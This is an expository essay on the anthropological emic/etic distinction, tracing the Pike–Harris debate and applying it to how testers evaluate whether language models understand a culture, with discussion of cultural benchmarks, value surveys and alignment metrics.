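# Insider and universal standards for testing whether an AI system understands a culture

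## Insider and outsider accounts of a culture

A description of a culture is *emic* if it uses the categories that the culture's own members use. It is *etic* if it uses categories meant to apply to any culture, so that researchers can compare cultures. Both words come from linguistics and date from 1954. Anthropologists argued over them for about three decades, and psychologists adopted them. Anyone testing whether an AI system understands a culture has to choose between the same two standards.

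Suppose a company wants to offer a chatbot in Indonesia and has to show that it understands the people who will use it. The chatbot runs on a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues and uses those predictions to build its answers. For an etic test, the company's testers could take questions from the World Values Survey, which interviewers ask in much the same words in many countries, and use them as prompts, the text that the model responds to. One such question is "How important is God in your life, on a scale from 1 to 10?" The testers would compare the model's answer to each question with the average among Indonesian respondents, then calculate an overall score that they could compare with the same model's score for Morocco or Peru.

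Researchers could also use an emic test, in which they ask one group, such as Minangkabau villagers in West Sumatra, what a stranger must grasp to understand their life, and let them judge the model's answers by that standard. The Minangkabau are Muslims, and they pass ancestral land down through the mother's line. Villagers may care a good deal whether the model can explain how a family reconciles the two, and very little which number it picks on a survey's 1-to-10 scale. A model could come close to the national average on every survey question and still give a Minangkabau family bad advice about an inheritance, or it could explain Minangkabau land customs well and be badly wrong about what most Indonesians value.

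Each question or task in either test is called an item. A benchmark is a fixed set of items, with a scoring rule, that testers use to compare models.

Many of the arguments for and against each standard emerged in a long disagreement between the linguist Kenneth Pike, who coined the terms "emic" and "etic," and the anthropologist Marvin Harris, who used them for a different purpose.

### From speech sounds to behaviour

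Pike (1912–2000) spent much of his life studying languages that nobody had yet written down. *Kenneth Lee Pike* (Headland, 2004) recounts that when he went to live with the Mixtec people of southern Mexico in 1935, neither he nor his hosts knew Spanish, so he had to learn Mixtec through Mixtec itself. A linguist in that position starts with phonetics, the study of speech sounds and how people produce them. Phoneticians have a notation meant to cover every sound in every language. *Emic and etic* (Mostowlansky and Rota, 2020) gives the example of the French *cher* and the English *sheep*, which begin with the same sound and so get the same symbol.

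Speakers ignore many differences that a phonetician can hear, and phonemics is the study of which differences matter to them. The difference between r and l matters in English, where *rip* and *lip* are different words, but not in Japanese, where no two words differ only in that way. A Scot and a Londoner pronounce the r in *great* quite differently, but English speakers hear the same word. To find out which differences matter, linguists replace one sound in a word with another and ask a native speaker whether it is still the same word.

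Speakers can make that judgement without knowing how they make it. *History and Significance of the Emic/Etic Distinction* (Harris, 1976) gives the example of the two p's in *paper*, of which only the first is pronounced with a puff of air. Asking English speakers to work out whether the two are one unit or two would not settle the matter. An emic account can therefore go well beyond what people can say about themselves, and a tester who relies on interviews has to allow for that.

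Pike thought that talk and other behaviour formed a single whole and wanted one method for studying both. In 1954 he coined *etic* and *emic*, from *phonetic* and *phonemic*, to name "two basic standpoints from which a human observer can describe human behavior". From the etic standpoint, a researcher draws up a classification in advance, such as one that divides speech acts into statements, orders and promises, and applies it to different societies. From the emic standpoint, the researcher studies one culture at a time, without a ready-made classification, and tries to discover which distinctions its members make, consciously or not.

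In Pike's example, two members of a parliament make word-for-word the same speech, one to get a bill passed and the other to delay it until it fails. Etically, the speeches are one kind of event, but emically they are two. Pike stated the general rule in a later edition of his work, which Harris quotes. Units differ etically when instruments can measure a difference between them, and emically "only when they elicit different responses from people acting within the system". The two speeches differ emically because other members would respond to them differently, even though a tape recorder would not detect a difference.

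Pike held that a researcher needs both standpoints. He compared them to the two pictures in a stereoscope, which show the same object from slightly different angles and give depth only when viewed together. One passage in the 1967 edition of his *Language in Relation to a Unified Theory of the Structure of Human Behavior* is headed "Caution – Not a Dichotomy". But Pike thought the emic standpoint gave deeper insight because it brings out the motives and attitudes of the people concerned. Etic data were "the starting point of analysis", and the researcher would refine the etic description step by step until, in principle though probably never in practice, a wholly emic one replaced it.

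### Harris and the calves

In 1964 Harris, then at Columbia University, adopted the terms emic and etic for his own programme, which he called cultural materialism and which looks for the causes of what people do in economic, biological and environmental conditions. He defined emic statements as resting on distinctions that the actors themselves regard as appropriate, and etic statements as resting on "phenomenal distinctions judged appropriate by the community of scientific observers". In practice, a researcher writing an emic account has to talk with an informant, a member of the culture who answers questions, until it becomes clear how the informant organises some part of life, whereas an etic account does not logically require that conversation. Pike wanted to work from etic towards emic, but Harris wanted etic results for their own sake, and then an explanation of where the two accounts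 agree and differ.

In southern India, the insider and outsider accounts differed widely. Farmers told Harris that they treated and fed male and female calves alike, but males were significantly more likely to die, according to figures that Mostowlansky and Rota describe without giving the rates. The farmers said this was because males are weaker. Harris noted that Hindu teaching forbade the farmers to slaughter cattle and that they had no use for male animals to pull ploughs or carts. He concluded that they were culling the males by starving and neglecting them, and by pulling them off their mothers' teats.

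The farmers' account explains how people who sincerely hold to the ban on slaughter can live with herds in which few males survive, and it lets a visitor predict what they will say about it. It gives no good reason why so many more males than females die. Harris's account does, and it implies that the gap should be smaller wherever farmers plough with oxen. But by his own rules, his account is weak on whether farmers mean the calves to die. An observer can count deaths and watch somebody pull a calf away, but Harris insisted that a researcher can find out what a farmer intends only by asking.

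A more recent case suggests that one person can give both accounts. Village Square's *The unsuitable boy of India's cattle economy* reports a Gujarat farmer's estimate that two of every four newborn male calves die naturally within six months, while almost all the females grow up. The article raises the suspicion of selective weeding. One farmer's estimate and one writer's suspicion are weak evidence, but the farmer himself volunteered that the males have no economic use as adults. Here the insider stated the motive that Harris had to supply from outside.

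Asked why so many male calves die, one language model might give the farmers' explanation, that males are weaker, and another might give Harris's, that farmers with no use for males let them starve. Which answer is scored as correct depends on whose account the tester uses as the standard. A tester who has not decided beforehand which answer counts as understanding, or whether a good answer must contain both, will end up rewarding one of them by accident.

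Harris thought insiders' accounts had some value. In a small Brazilian town, he noticed children going to school or to the weekly market in only one shoe. When he asked about it, the children and their parents told him that two shoes were better. Brothers and sisters were sharing a pair because the household was poor. Without asking, an observer could reasonably have guessed that the children preferred one shoe to two because they liked going barefoot. Harris wrote, "Everything that we human beings experience or do is real", and added that not all of it explains equally well why people do what they do.

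### The 1988 debate

Pike and Harris met in November 1988 at the annual meeting of the American Anthropological Association in Phoenix, Arizona. About 600 anthropologists attended their exchange, which lasted four and a half hours. Headland, who moderated, remembered it as "vigorous but cordial". Headland (1990) published the papers in *Emics and etics*.

They disagreed about whether etic categories are anything more than the emic categories of scientists. Pike said they are not. He argued that scholars, like everyone else, grow up in a language and a profession. They are "creatures of their scientifically and naturally categorized linguistic environment" and may not notice how local their own point of view is. The categories they take to be neutral are therefore the insider view of one small community. This argument is strong, and it also applies to the worldwide survey, since particular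 scholars at particular universities chose what to ask.

Harris replied to the objection twice, and the earlier reply is the weaker. In 1976 he granted it "a grain of truth" but then treated it as a repeat of Bishop Berkeley's view that nothing exists outside minds. Yet someone can believe that calves exist and die and still think that the categories scientists use to sort the deaths have a local history. In Phoenix, Harris allowed that scientists have an emics, but argued that it is of a special kind because their task is to build a comparative science of all societies. He warned that if everyone's categories stood on the same footing, "the very notion of etics would have to be abandoned", and with it any hope of a science of social life. This warning does not show that Pike was wrong. The argument about the scientists' task is stronger, but it implies that a category deserves its standing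 only if it supports comparisons and predictions that hold up in many places, however good its author's intentions.

Harris's work on speech shows how hard it is to keep the observer's own culture out of an etic description. In 1968 he wrote that meaning was out of reach from an etic point of view. By 1976 he had changed his mind, partly because of video recordings from New York households. In one of them, a mother tells her eight-year-old son twelve times in thirty-four minutes to leave the dog alone. Across the households studied, people ignored requests about one and a half times as often as they complied with them. Harris argued that observers can code "leave him alone" as a request from its surface meaning, which is etic. Whether the mother expected the boy to obey or only wanted to show disapproval is an emic question that only asking could settle.

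He anticipated the objection that surface meaning depends on distinctions native speakers make. He answered that observers who know the language already know these distinctions and need no informant. That holds for practical purposes, and several of the coders in the New York study were not native speakers of English. But it also concedes much of Pike's position, since the observers can code only because they have learned a set of categories from inside some language.

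Pike and Harris also disagreed over who decides whether a description is right. Pike argued, for example, that an observer could record every movement of a family eating together in the morning and still not have recorded a breakfast, because the family's own categories make it one. A description without those categories misses what the people were doing, however exact its measurements. For Harris, validity depended on agreement among observers, whether or not the people described would accept the distinctions. Etic analyses "stand or fall" on what they contribute to general theories of how societies become different or alike. The calf example best supports this view. If a description needed the farmers' approval, nobody could report the culling, or any pattern that no individual intends or that people have reason not to see.

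The two men disagree less than they seem to. Harris also let informants judge claims about what informants think. Suppose a researcher learns that a community forbids sex between close relatives and infers that it must also forbid marriage between certain cousins. If informants say that such marriages are fine, the researcher has got the rule wrong, and Harris considered failed predictions like this the normal way to discover such errors. But he denied that a correct account of people's rules would predict what they actually do.

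In 1968, twenty years before Phoenix, he had also made a more damaging charge. He wrote that in emic research "the ethnographer teaches the informant how to teach the ethnographer" to think in the appropriate emic terms. Informants learn from the questions what kind of answer the ethnographer wants, then present the ethnographer's own structure as their view of the world. The same charge could be made against anyone who trains local people to rate a model's answers and then pays them for their ratings.

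Pike's rule suggests a possible reply. It requires different responses "from people acting within the system", which can naturally be read to include responses that no researcher has prompted, such as who walks out during the speech and who settles in for a long night. Such behavior is hard to teach. Harris, however, ruled out this kind of evidence. He maintained that watching people in the ordinary course of events yields only etic distinctions and that emic ones require questioning, the procedure his own charge had put in doubt. A researcher who rejects this restriction can use both observation and questioning, and can be more confident that a category is the insiders' own when people also act on it unasked.

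### What the two words do not mean

By the late 1980s, scholars in various fields were using *emic* and *etic* as synonyms for several other pairs of terms, such as verbal and nonverbal or description and theory. Three of these confusions are harmful in testing.

The distinction between emic (insider) and etic (observer) accounts is separate from the one between subjective and objective accounts, because insiders can report their own categories carefully and accurately, and observers can let prejudice distort what they enter on a standard form. Harris told the audience in Phoenix that the difference between emic and etic depends strictly on the operations that observers use.

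Whether an account is emic or etic also does not depend on whether the person giving it is a member of the culture. The anthropologists John Fischer and Ward Goodenough, both outsiders, classified the same households on the Pacific islands of Truk. Some married men there lived with their fathers, and the fathers lived with their own mothers-in-law. Fischer called the arrangement patrilocal, meaning residence with the father, which is what a visitor would see. Goodenough classed it as residence with the mother's brother, although the mother's brother lived elsewhere, because the Trukese reckoned descent through women and did not, as he understood them, think of themselves as moving in with a father. Harris called Fischer's description etic and Goodenough's emic. Members of a culture can also supply etic data, as when an informant lists everybody she dealt with during a day because a researcher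 has asked for a complete list. If she names only the people who matter to her, the data are emic. Similarly, hiring two hundred Indonesians to fill in a questionnaire that somebody else wrote does not make a benchmark emic.

Emic and etic are most easily confused with *specific and universal*, since Pike himself listed etic units as valid across cultures and emic units as belonging to one culture at a time. Harris objected that how widely something occurs has to be settled by research, not by definition. Alfred Kroeber had worked out a short list of distinctions, including generation, sex and relative age, from which many societies build their kinship vocabularies. Goodenough called these distinctions etic because anthropologists use them to compare societies. Harris called them emic because they describe how people think about their relatives, and he held that they stay emic however many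 societies they turn up in: "Once an eme, always an eme." Goodenough's usage is more convenient for anyone building a comparative instrument, but Harris's objection is still useful, because etic categories are meant to apply everywhere and may not. A scale can be etic in design and still fit hardly anyone outside the country where it was written.

### Where the terms went

After the Phoenix debate, anthropologists mostly stopped arguing about *emic* and *etic*. Mostowlansky and Rota give several reasons. Harris was by then outside the main discussions, and if younger colleagues cited him, it was as an example of an old-fashioned approach. Postcolonial and poststructuralist writers had made many anthropologists suspicious of cross-cultural comparison and of claims to objectivity. Interest in Marxian materialism, on which Harris had drawn, fell with the end of the Cold War. *Émique* (2017)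 puts more of the blame on the debaters, saying that Harris had "hardened" Pike's opposition and that the polemic "died from its own excesses". Anthropologists mostly stopped using *etic* but kept *emic* as a loose word for the point of view of the people under study. They also pursued their interest in that point of view under other names, such as the "thick description" that Clifford Geertz took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle.

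Psychologists kept both terms, *emic* and *etic*. *Audience Culture and Psychological Explanation* (Serpell, 1990), a paper on psychological theory, has a section on the "Emic-Etic Formulation". The Phoenix volume, with a preface by Headland, Pike and Harris, includes a chapter by John Berry on the standing of the terms in cross-cultural psychology. The reason is probably practical. An anthropologist who gives up comparison can do without the word *etic*, but a psychologist who takes a questionnaire from Canada to India still needs it, because critics will first ask whether the questions mean the same thing to people there.

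That work also produced the terms *imposed etic* and *derived etic*, both of which appear in the title of Berry's chapter. An imposed etic is a scale that researchers make in one culture and apply to others without checking that it fits them. A derived etic is a common scale that researchers build from what several separate insider studies share. Berry described three successive stages of research: imposed etic, emic study and derived etic. Under Harris's rule, a derived etic would not be etic because it is made of insiders' categories, but psychologists sided with Goodenough.

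The terms people use to argue about whether a test is good also come from psychology. A *construct* is what a test is meant to measure but nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence or, here, understanding of a culture. *Reliability* is whether repeated measurement gives the same result, and *validity* is whether the test measures the construct its makers say it measures. A test can be highly reliable without being valid. If Harris had gone back to the same farmers every year and heard each time that they fed all calves alike, his interviews would have been highly reliable. They would also have been a valid measure of how the farmers described their treatment of cattle, but not of how much milk the male calves got, however many more interviews he did.

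## Deciding what the test has to show

Before the testers of the Indonesian chatbot choose between an emic and an etic standard, they have to decide what claim the score should support. "It understands Indonesians" could mean that the model can name the main public holidays, or that a widow could use the funeral notice it drafts for her. In *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026) define the construct first and keep that definition separate from the questions that measure it. They warn that a model can seem culturally competent just by conversing fluently in the local language. Testers who have not said what they are looking for can mistake that fluency for understanding.

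### Five claims

The simplest claim testers can make is that the model knows facts about a culture, such as how the Minangkabau pass on ancestral land. "Knows" here describes only the model's answers. Testers might instead claim that the model can predict members' answers, such as what share of Indonesians would rate the importance of God as 10 out of 10. Or they might claim that the model's own answers match the members' answers, so that it also gives a 10 when the prompt doesn't mention Indonesia. Researchers call this match *cultural alignment*, a term that also covers behaviour that fits a population's norms. Testers might also claim that the model acts acceptably among members, for instance by drafting a letter to an uncle about a land dispute without insulting him. The last claim is that the model writes as if it were a member, using "our land" where a visitor would use "their land".

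A model can meet one of these claims and fail the others. A pollster can predict how a party's supporters will answer without agreeing with them, and a model that rates the importance of God at 1 could still estimate the Indonesian figures correctly. A model that picks the middle of every scale will be fairly close to most populations even if it has no information about them. Stated values are also a poor guide to conduct. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Li and colleagues (2025) in which models that stated very little bias still treated social groups differently in simulations. A model can also sound like an insider and be wrong, for example by writing "we Minangkabau leave our ancestral land to our sons".

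The claims are somewhat linked, since it is hard to write an acceptable letter about land without knowing who has authority over it. But the links are weak enough that each claim needs its own test, which can be etic or emic.

| Claim | Etic test | Emic test |
|---|---|---|
| Knows facts | Ask about the same topics in every country, such as staple foods and public holidays, and mark the answers against a fixed answer key (the list of answers that count as correct) | Let villagers decide what a competent adult has to know and which answers are right |
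| Predicts members' answers | Ask for the share of people who would choose each answer in a worldwide survey, and compare it with the real shares | Ask how members would answer questions that they themselves argue about, in their own terms |
| Gives the same answers as members | Put the worldwide survey to the model and measure the distance from each population's answers | Put to the model dilemmas that members recognise from their own lives, and compare its verdicts and reasons with theirs |
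| Acts acceptably | Set the same task everywhere, such as declining an invitation, and rate the results on one politeness scale | Let members say what went wrong, and watch whether they send the letter, rewrite it or give up |
| Speaks as a member | Apply one definition of insider language to texts about every country | Show members unlabelled texts and ask which of them one of their own could have written |

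Etic instruments for the matching claim already exist. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes the Values Survey Module, whose 24 questions place respondents on six cultural dimensions, and GlobalOpinionQA, which combines questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Some researchers now choose etic items more carefully. Under a scoring guide in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a question earns full marks only if it sets defensible priorities against each other and ranking them differently could change the decision, not just its wording. This removes a lot of trivia, but the priorities have to come from recognised value frameworks, so a dilemma that troubles every Minangkabau family could still score zero if the frameworks have no dimension for it.

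Testers most easily overlook the claim about acting acceptably, because many of the tasks do not look cultural. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) points out that Koreans often begin an e-mail to a superior with a remark about the season or the weather, and that benchmarks built around English rarely take this into account. It also quotes a Korean user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and felt "a bit offended" when it switched to informal speech, a problem that a test of factual knowledge would not have caught. The paper concludes that testers should examine every choice in an evaluation for cultural assumptions. This is good advice, but it has no obvious stopping point unless testers state the claim they are testing. If the company claims only that the chatbot knows Indonesian tax deadlines, testers do not need to check its seasonal greetings.

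A company that sells advice mostly needs evidence about knowledge and conduct. A researcher who wants to use a model in place of survey respondents needs evidence about prediction. A match between the model's own values and the population's matters most when the model gives opinions or makes decisions for people. A good score on values can't replace evidence about knowledge, conduct or prediction.

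### What existing benchmarks test

AlKhamissi and colleagues hand-picked 20 benchmarks to cover different kinds of task and sorted them by four ways of framing culture. Culture as *knowledge* is a stock of facts and traditions. Culture as *preference* is a set of shared attitudes, usually taken from surveys or pooled ratings. Culture as *dynamics*, which their abstract calls "performance", is something people do in particular situations, through talk, stories and displays of emotion. Benchmarks that frame culture as *bias* test for stereotypes and discrimination in what the model writes. Most of the prominent benchmarks treat culture as knowledge or preference.

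These framings only partly match the five claims. "Preference" can mean both predicting a group's judgement and sharing it, which is the distinction a tester most needs to keep. No framing corresponds to speaking as a member. The bias framing covers a danger that the five claims omit, since a chatbot could serve Javanese users well on all five and still repeat insults about Papuans to them.

The review also identifies six recurring faults and uses a 21-row table to show which benchmarks have them. The most common, marked for 20 benchmarks, is reliance on platforms such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male. In 16 benchmarks, a few annotators, the people who label the data, are taken to represent a whole group. Seven reduce moral judgement to survey scales or yes-or-no answers. Six treat countries as cultures, six assume a consensus where people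 disagree, and four strip situations of their context.

The marking is uneven. The benchmark BBQ has no mark in the table for lack of context, despite being criticised in the text for ignoring social history. NormAd, which covers etiquette in 75 countries, has no mark for treating countries as cultures. The six faults therefore work better as a checklist than as a measurement of the field. How serious each fault is also depends on the claim being tested. Taking the majority's answer as correct is reasonable for testing whether a model can predict what most Indonesians would say, but it is a bad mistake for testing whether the model understands what Indonesians are arguing about.

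A larger survey, *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* (Wu, Chin and colleagues, 2025), classified 105 benchmarks by which group they concern, which parts of culture they cover, and whether they test only for the majority view or also for diversity within the group. Region accounted for 37.9% of the group definitions and language for 28.9%. Social and political relations made up 25.1% of the subject matter, and speech and language 20.9%. All but three of the benchmarks (97.1%) tested only for the majority view.

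AlKhamissi and colleagues found an assumption of consensus in only six of their 21 rows. The difference probably comes from definitions, because a benchmark can target the typical member of a group without having annotators vote. Wu and colleagues' framework is more useful for finding gaps, such as the absence of anything on a given religious minority, while AlKhamissi and colleagues' closer reading shows how a benchmark distorts a group it does cover. A tester also has to ask what the model must do, which is not among Wu and colleagues' three questions. A benchmark could cover Minangkabau inheritance in all its diversity and still leave open whether a high score means the model can recite the rules, predict a family's choice or write the letter.

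### Testing a general skill instead

Saha, Pandey and Choudhury (2025) argue in *Meta-Cultural Competence* that building more benchmarks for particular cultures is the wrong approach. Any combination of region, age, religion, occupation or interest can define a group with its own culture; they give the example of dog lovers from Albuquerque. Benchmarks will always miss some groups, and the groups they cover will themselves change.

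They make the point with a thought experiment that extends an earlier one by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two pairs of friends, split between two islands, take turns talking by telegraph. An octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns of both conversations so well that it can cut the line and answer in place of the friends on one island. Then a third pair arrives, with a different shared past. The octopus would do better to notice that the pattern has changed, keep the conversation going and learn the new pattern quickly, because imitating the first two pairs will not help it for long.

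Saha and colleagues call the corresponding skill in an AI system *meta-cultural competence* and divide it into two parts. The first, variational awareness, means that the model's answers reflect how much a practice varies between groups. The second, explication and negotiation, means that the system makes clear what it does not know about the user's culture and finds out without asking too many questions.

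They offer a way to measure the first part. About two-thirds of countries drive on the right. If someone asks which side people drive on and names no country, the model should spread its probability over both answers. If the question mentions Kenya, nearly all the probability should move to one of them. Entropy measures the spread:

H = −Σ p(d) log₂ p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability the model gives to answer d. The entropy, H, is 0.92 when two answers have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, and 0 when the model is certain of one answer. The measure of awareness, Δ, is the entropy when no country is named minus the entropy when one is, averaged over the countries. A positive Δ means naming the country reduced the model's uncertainty on average, as it should.

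As a demonstration, they put 25 questions about each of five countries to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. It answered 36% of the questions about the United States correctly and 44% of those about Iran. But naming the United States reduced its uncertainty on 48% of the questions, while naming Iran did so on 24%. Average Δ was positive only for the United States, at 0.094, and in every country the spread of scores across questions was much larger than the average. The test covered one small, old model and very few questions, so it supports the modest conclusion that factual accuracy and variational awareness need not go together.

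The measure can give a high score to a model that is confidently wrong, and more data would not fix this. A model that became certain that Kenyans drive on the right would get an excellent Δ, although they drive on the left. Saha and colleagues deliberately separated awareness from knowledge, so a tester who uses their measure still has to test knowledge. Testers also need the model's answer probabilities, which closed models do not always provide. Saha and colleagues leave open how to measure explication and negotiation.

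The construct is etic, since it is meant to apply to any culture. But to meet it, a system has to do something like emic fieldwork, such as Pike's among the Mixtec. Only members of the culture can judge whether the system has learned the right thing, so a general test cannot fully replace local ones.

Dev and colleagues try to combine the two. They divide cultural intelligence into *sensing* that a request depends on culture, *scoping* which culture it concerns, and *fluency* in responding. A user who mentions *poriyal*, for example, is probably asking in a Tamil context. Unlike Saha and colleagues, they include accurate local knowledge in fluency. That knowledge is probably more useful than a general skill to a company entering one country, but the general skill matters more when users could come from anywhere, because the company cannot prepare for each group.

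### Why an insider's voice is not understanding

Two recent projects use the distinction between emic and etic to measure *stance*, meaning whether a text positions its speaker inside or outside a culture. In *InsideOut* (2025), Wan, Chen and Chang told models to play a reporter and write a complete interview script with a local person about their culture. They used 4,000 prompts, 400 for each of ten countries, and varied the interviewee's name, age, gender and occupation. A language model acting as a judge (an LLM judge) then decided whether the reporter's language suggested an outsider to the interviewee's culture. The outsider rate is the share of scripts where it did. Wan and colleagues also calculated the standard deviation of the ten countries' rates and the gap between the United States and the average of the other nine.

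The tests covered the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and four small open models. The reporter was an outsider in 5% to 21% of the scripts set in the United States, compared with 73% to 94% of those set in Papua New Guinea. For GPT-4o, the rate was 6.5% in the United States and averaged 58.2% elsewhere.

Outsider rates do not divide neatly between Western and non-Western countries. For India, the models Qwen and Mistral had outsider rates of 19% and 21%, about the same as DeepSeek's rate for the United States. Qwen and DeepSeek both come from Chinese companies, but they wrote as outsiders in 45% and 52% of the scripts set in China. The labels are also somewhat unreliable. On a sample of 100 scripts, agreement between two human annotators was 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the judge included, it was 0.53.

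Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026), in *Not What, But How*, applied the idea to real questions. Their framework, FRANZ, labels a response for stance, human-like cues, generalisations about groups and conversational quality. They collected about 376,000 posts from 57 Reddit forums, which they assigned to seven countries, and generated answers with three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Ministral 3 14B. The judge's task was to label stance without assessing factual correctness, using a definition of insider positioning that drew on the volume from the Phoenix debate. It labelled most answers as outsider, though it labelled Ministral's as insider more often than the other two models'. Two people checked a sample of the judge's labels. Both accepted nearly all the outsider labels, but one accepted all the insider labels and the other only 75%.

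Insider answers were also more likely to express emotion, validation or empathy. Part of that link may come from the method, because phrases with "I" and "we" can count as evidence for both, and the same Llama model judged both. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that human-like phrasing may lead evaluators to credit an answer with cultural nuance it lacks. Tuning a chatbot for a high insider rate might therefore make it more conversational.

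The strongest evidence that stance differs from understanding comes from Wan and colleagues' attempts to close the gap between countries. They first gave GPT-4o relevant documents about each culture, from Wikipedia or Reddit, and the bias did not shrink. Instructions about fairness and rounds of automatic revision did reduce it, but mostly by making the reporter an outsider everywhere. In a smaller sample, the most elaborate procedure raised GPT-4o's outsider rate from 0% to 80% for the United States and from 81% to 98% for Papua New Guinea. The spread between countries fell from 22.6 to 5.2, which counts as a large improvement. This may well be fairer to the interviewees, but it doesn't show that the model became better informed about Papua New Guinea.

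This use of "emic" also differs from the anthropologists' use. Goodenough did not have to write as a Trukese to give an emic account of households on Truk. A good foreign correspondent may ask elementary questions for the sake of readers at home. Stance is still worth measuring, because it can reveal that a model treats one country as normal and the others as exotic. In Wan and colleagues' data, the words most typical of the American interviews included "individualism" and "inclusion", while those most typical of the Chinese interviews included "lantern" and "dragon". Testers should report this as a finding about even-handedness.

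### Whose culture it is

Each of the five claims names a group. Testers usually choose a country because surveys sample by country, and Wan and colleagues defend this practice on the grounds that people in a country share schools and other institutions. AlKhamissi and colleagues object that states are political creations that contain a lot of variety, and that some benchmarks are even cruder. The SeaExam benchmark puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under a single label, and another treats Arabic as equivalent to "Middle Eastern culture".

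Language also has problems as a unit. Oh and colleagues note that many cultures can share a language and that one culture can use several, so a poor score in a language may reflect weak grammar, weak cultural knowledge or both. Pawar and colleagues caution that the Reddit country forums they used represent younger people who are online and fluent in English, and that their results describe Reddit communities rather than cultures.

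How much is lost by using countries is partly an empirical matter, and Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, have measured it for the matching claim. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They put its questions on values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, 20 times each, in English, and took each model's most frequent answer. For one person and one question, the alignment score is

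A = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of possible answers

If a person answers 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the model answers 5, the score is 1 − 3/11, or 0.73. Averaging over the questions gives one score for each person-model pair.

The formula favors answers near the middle of the scale. A model that always answers 5 can never score below 0.55 with anyone, whereas one that answers 10 can score as low as 0.09. The two models with the highest overall scores, Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.745 and Mistral Large at 0.708, also tended to answer near the middle. Their scores are therefore weak evidence that they share Europeans' values and no evidence that they understand those values.

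The differences between groups are more informative. Averaged over the models, alignment was highest in Sweden and lowest in Bulgaria, with a gap of 0.09. Protestants scored 0.05 higher than Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians, and people who felt financially comfortable scored 0.04 higher than those who struggled most. More educated people also scored higher. These gaps are small on a scale from 0 to 1, but alignment was consistently higher for better-off people in richer countries.

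Country alone explained between 7.3% (for Mistral Large) and 27.8% (for Claude Opus 4.6) of the variation in individual alignment scores. It explained at least as much as 15 social characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. The differences between countries hardly changed when Wightman and colleagues reweighted the national samples to make them socially alike, so they were not due to differences in those characteristics. Country and social characteristics together explained the most, but still less than half the variation for every model, so people of the same country, class and faith differed a good deal in how close they were to a model.

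The result also depends on what counts as a value. Country explained much less for most of the models, though not for Claude Opus 4.6, on 21 questions based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. In these questions, respondents say how much they resemble a person described in a sentence. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions, which covers topics such as the European Union and gay rights, may pick up a country's political climate and media. Survey researchers also disagree about how much country matters to people's own values. Ronald Fischer and Schwartz argue that values vary much more within countries than between them, while Plamen Akaliyski and colleagues defend the nation as a strong cultural unit.

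These percentages describe how closely people's answers match a model's, mostly in Europe, so the company in Indonesia cannot use them, but it can copy the design. If its testers record region, religion, education and income along with nationality, they can check whether the chatbot serves any group badly despite a good national average. For a claim about inheritance advice in West Sumatra, they should start with the Minangkabau and ask villagers and city dwellers, or men and women, separately whether they would accept the same answer.

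## Placing a model on universal value scales

Minangkabau villagers can judge whether the Indonesian company's chatbot gives good advice about inheritance, but not whether its answers about religion, work and family are closer to Swedes' answers than to Indonesians'. To make that comparison, the testers need a scale on which many populations already have scores. Most etic tests of language models use one that social scientists built for people.

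The procedure hardly varies from one scale to another. Testers take the questions from the survey, tell the model to answer only with a number or an option, and ask each question in several wordings. They convert the answers into scores with the formula the survey's makers use for people, then measure how far these scores are from each country's scores. Many testers repeat the procedure after telling the model to answer as a person from a particular country.

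### Four instruments

Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, derived his first dimensions of national culture from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. There are now six: power distance (how readily people accept that power is unequal), individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. His Values Survey Module has four questions for each, such as how important it is to have a boss you can respect. Sukiennik, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, give the scoring formula:

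D = λ₁(Q₁ − Q₂) + λ₂(Q₃ − Q₄) + C

Each Q is a group's average answer to one question, the λs are weights that Hofstede fixed, and C moves the score into a convenient range. Because the formula describes groups, a tester who applies it to a model treats the model as a country. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, object that this assumes a model's answers correlate along the same dimensions as people's, and their objection applies to every instrument here.

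Shalom Schwartz distinguished ten basic values, including security, tradition and self-direction. He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. A tester can check how highly a model rates each value, and also whether its answers show the same conflicts between values as people's answers do.

GLOBE, a leadership study that Robert House and colleagues published in 2004, covers 62 societies. The researchers surveyed managers on nine dimensions, including future orientation, assertiveness and gender egalitarianism, with separate questions about how things are and how they should be. They grouped the societies into ten clusters, such as Nordic Europe and Confucian Asia, and put Indonesia in the same cluster as India and Iran.

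The World Values Survey has better samples because its interviewers question nationally representative groups of adults. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to place countries on a chart called the *cultural map*. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance, gender equality and environmental protection. The other runs from traditional values, which stress religion, family and authority, to secular ones.

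### From ten answers to a point on a map

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for placing a language model on this map, and the 2024 journal version extends the work to newer models. The ten questions concern happiness, trust in people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, homosexuality, abortion, national pride, aims for the country and qualities children should learn. Each question follows a sentence such as "You are an average human being responding to the following survey question." The model needs a role like this because some questions assume a nationality or personal experience that it lacks.

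Tao and colleagues based the map on 393,536 survey responses from people in 112 countries and territories, collected between 2005 and 2022 by the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They dropped five countries where at least one question had no valid answers.

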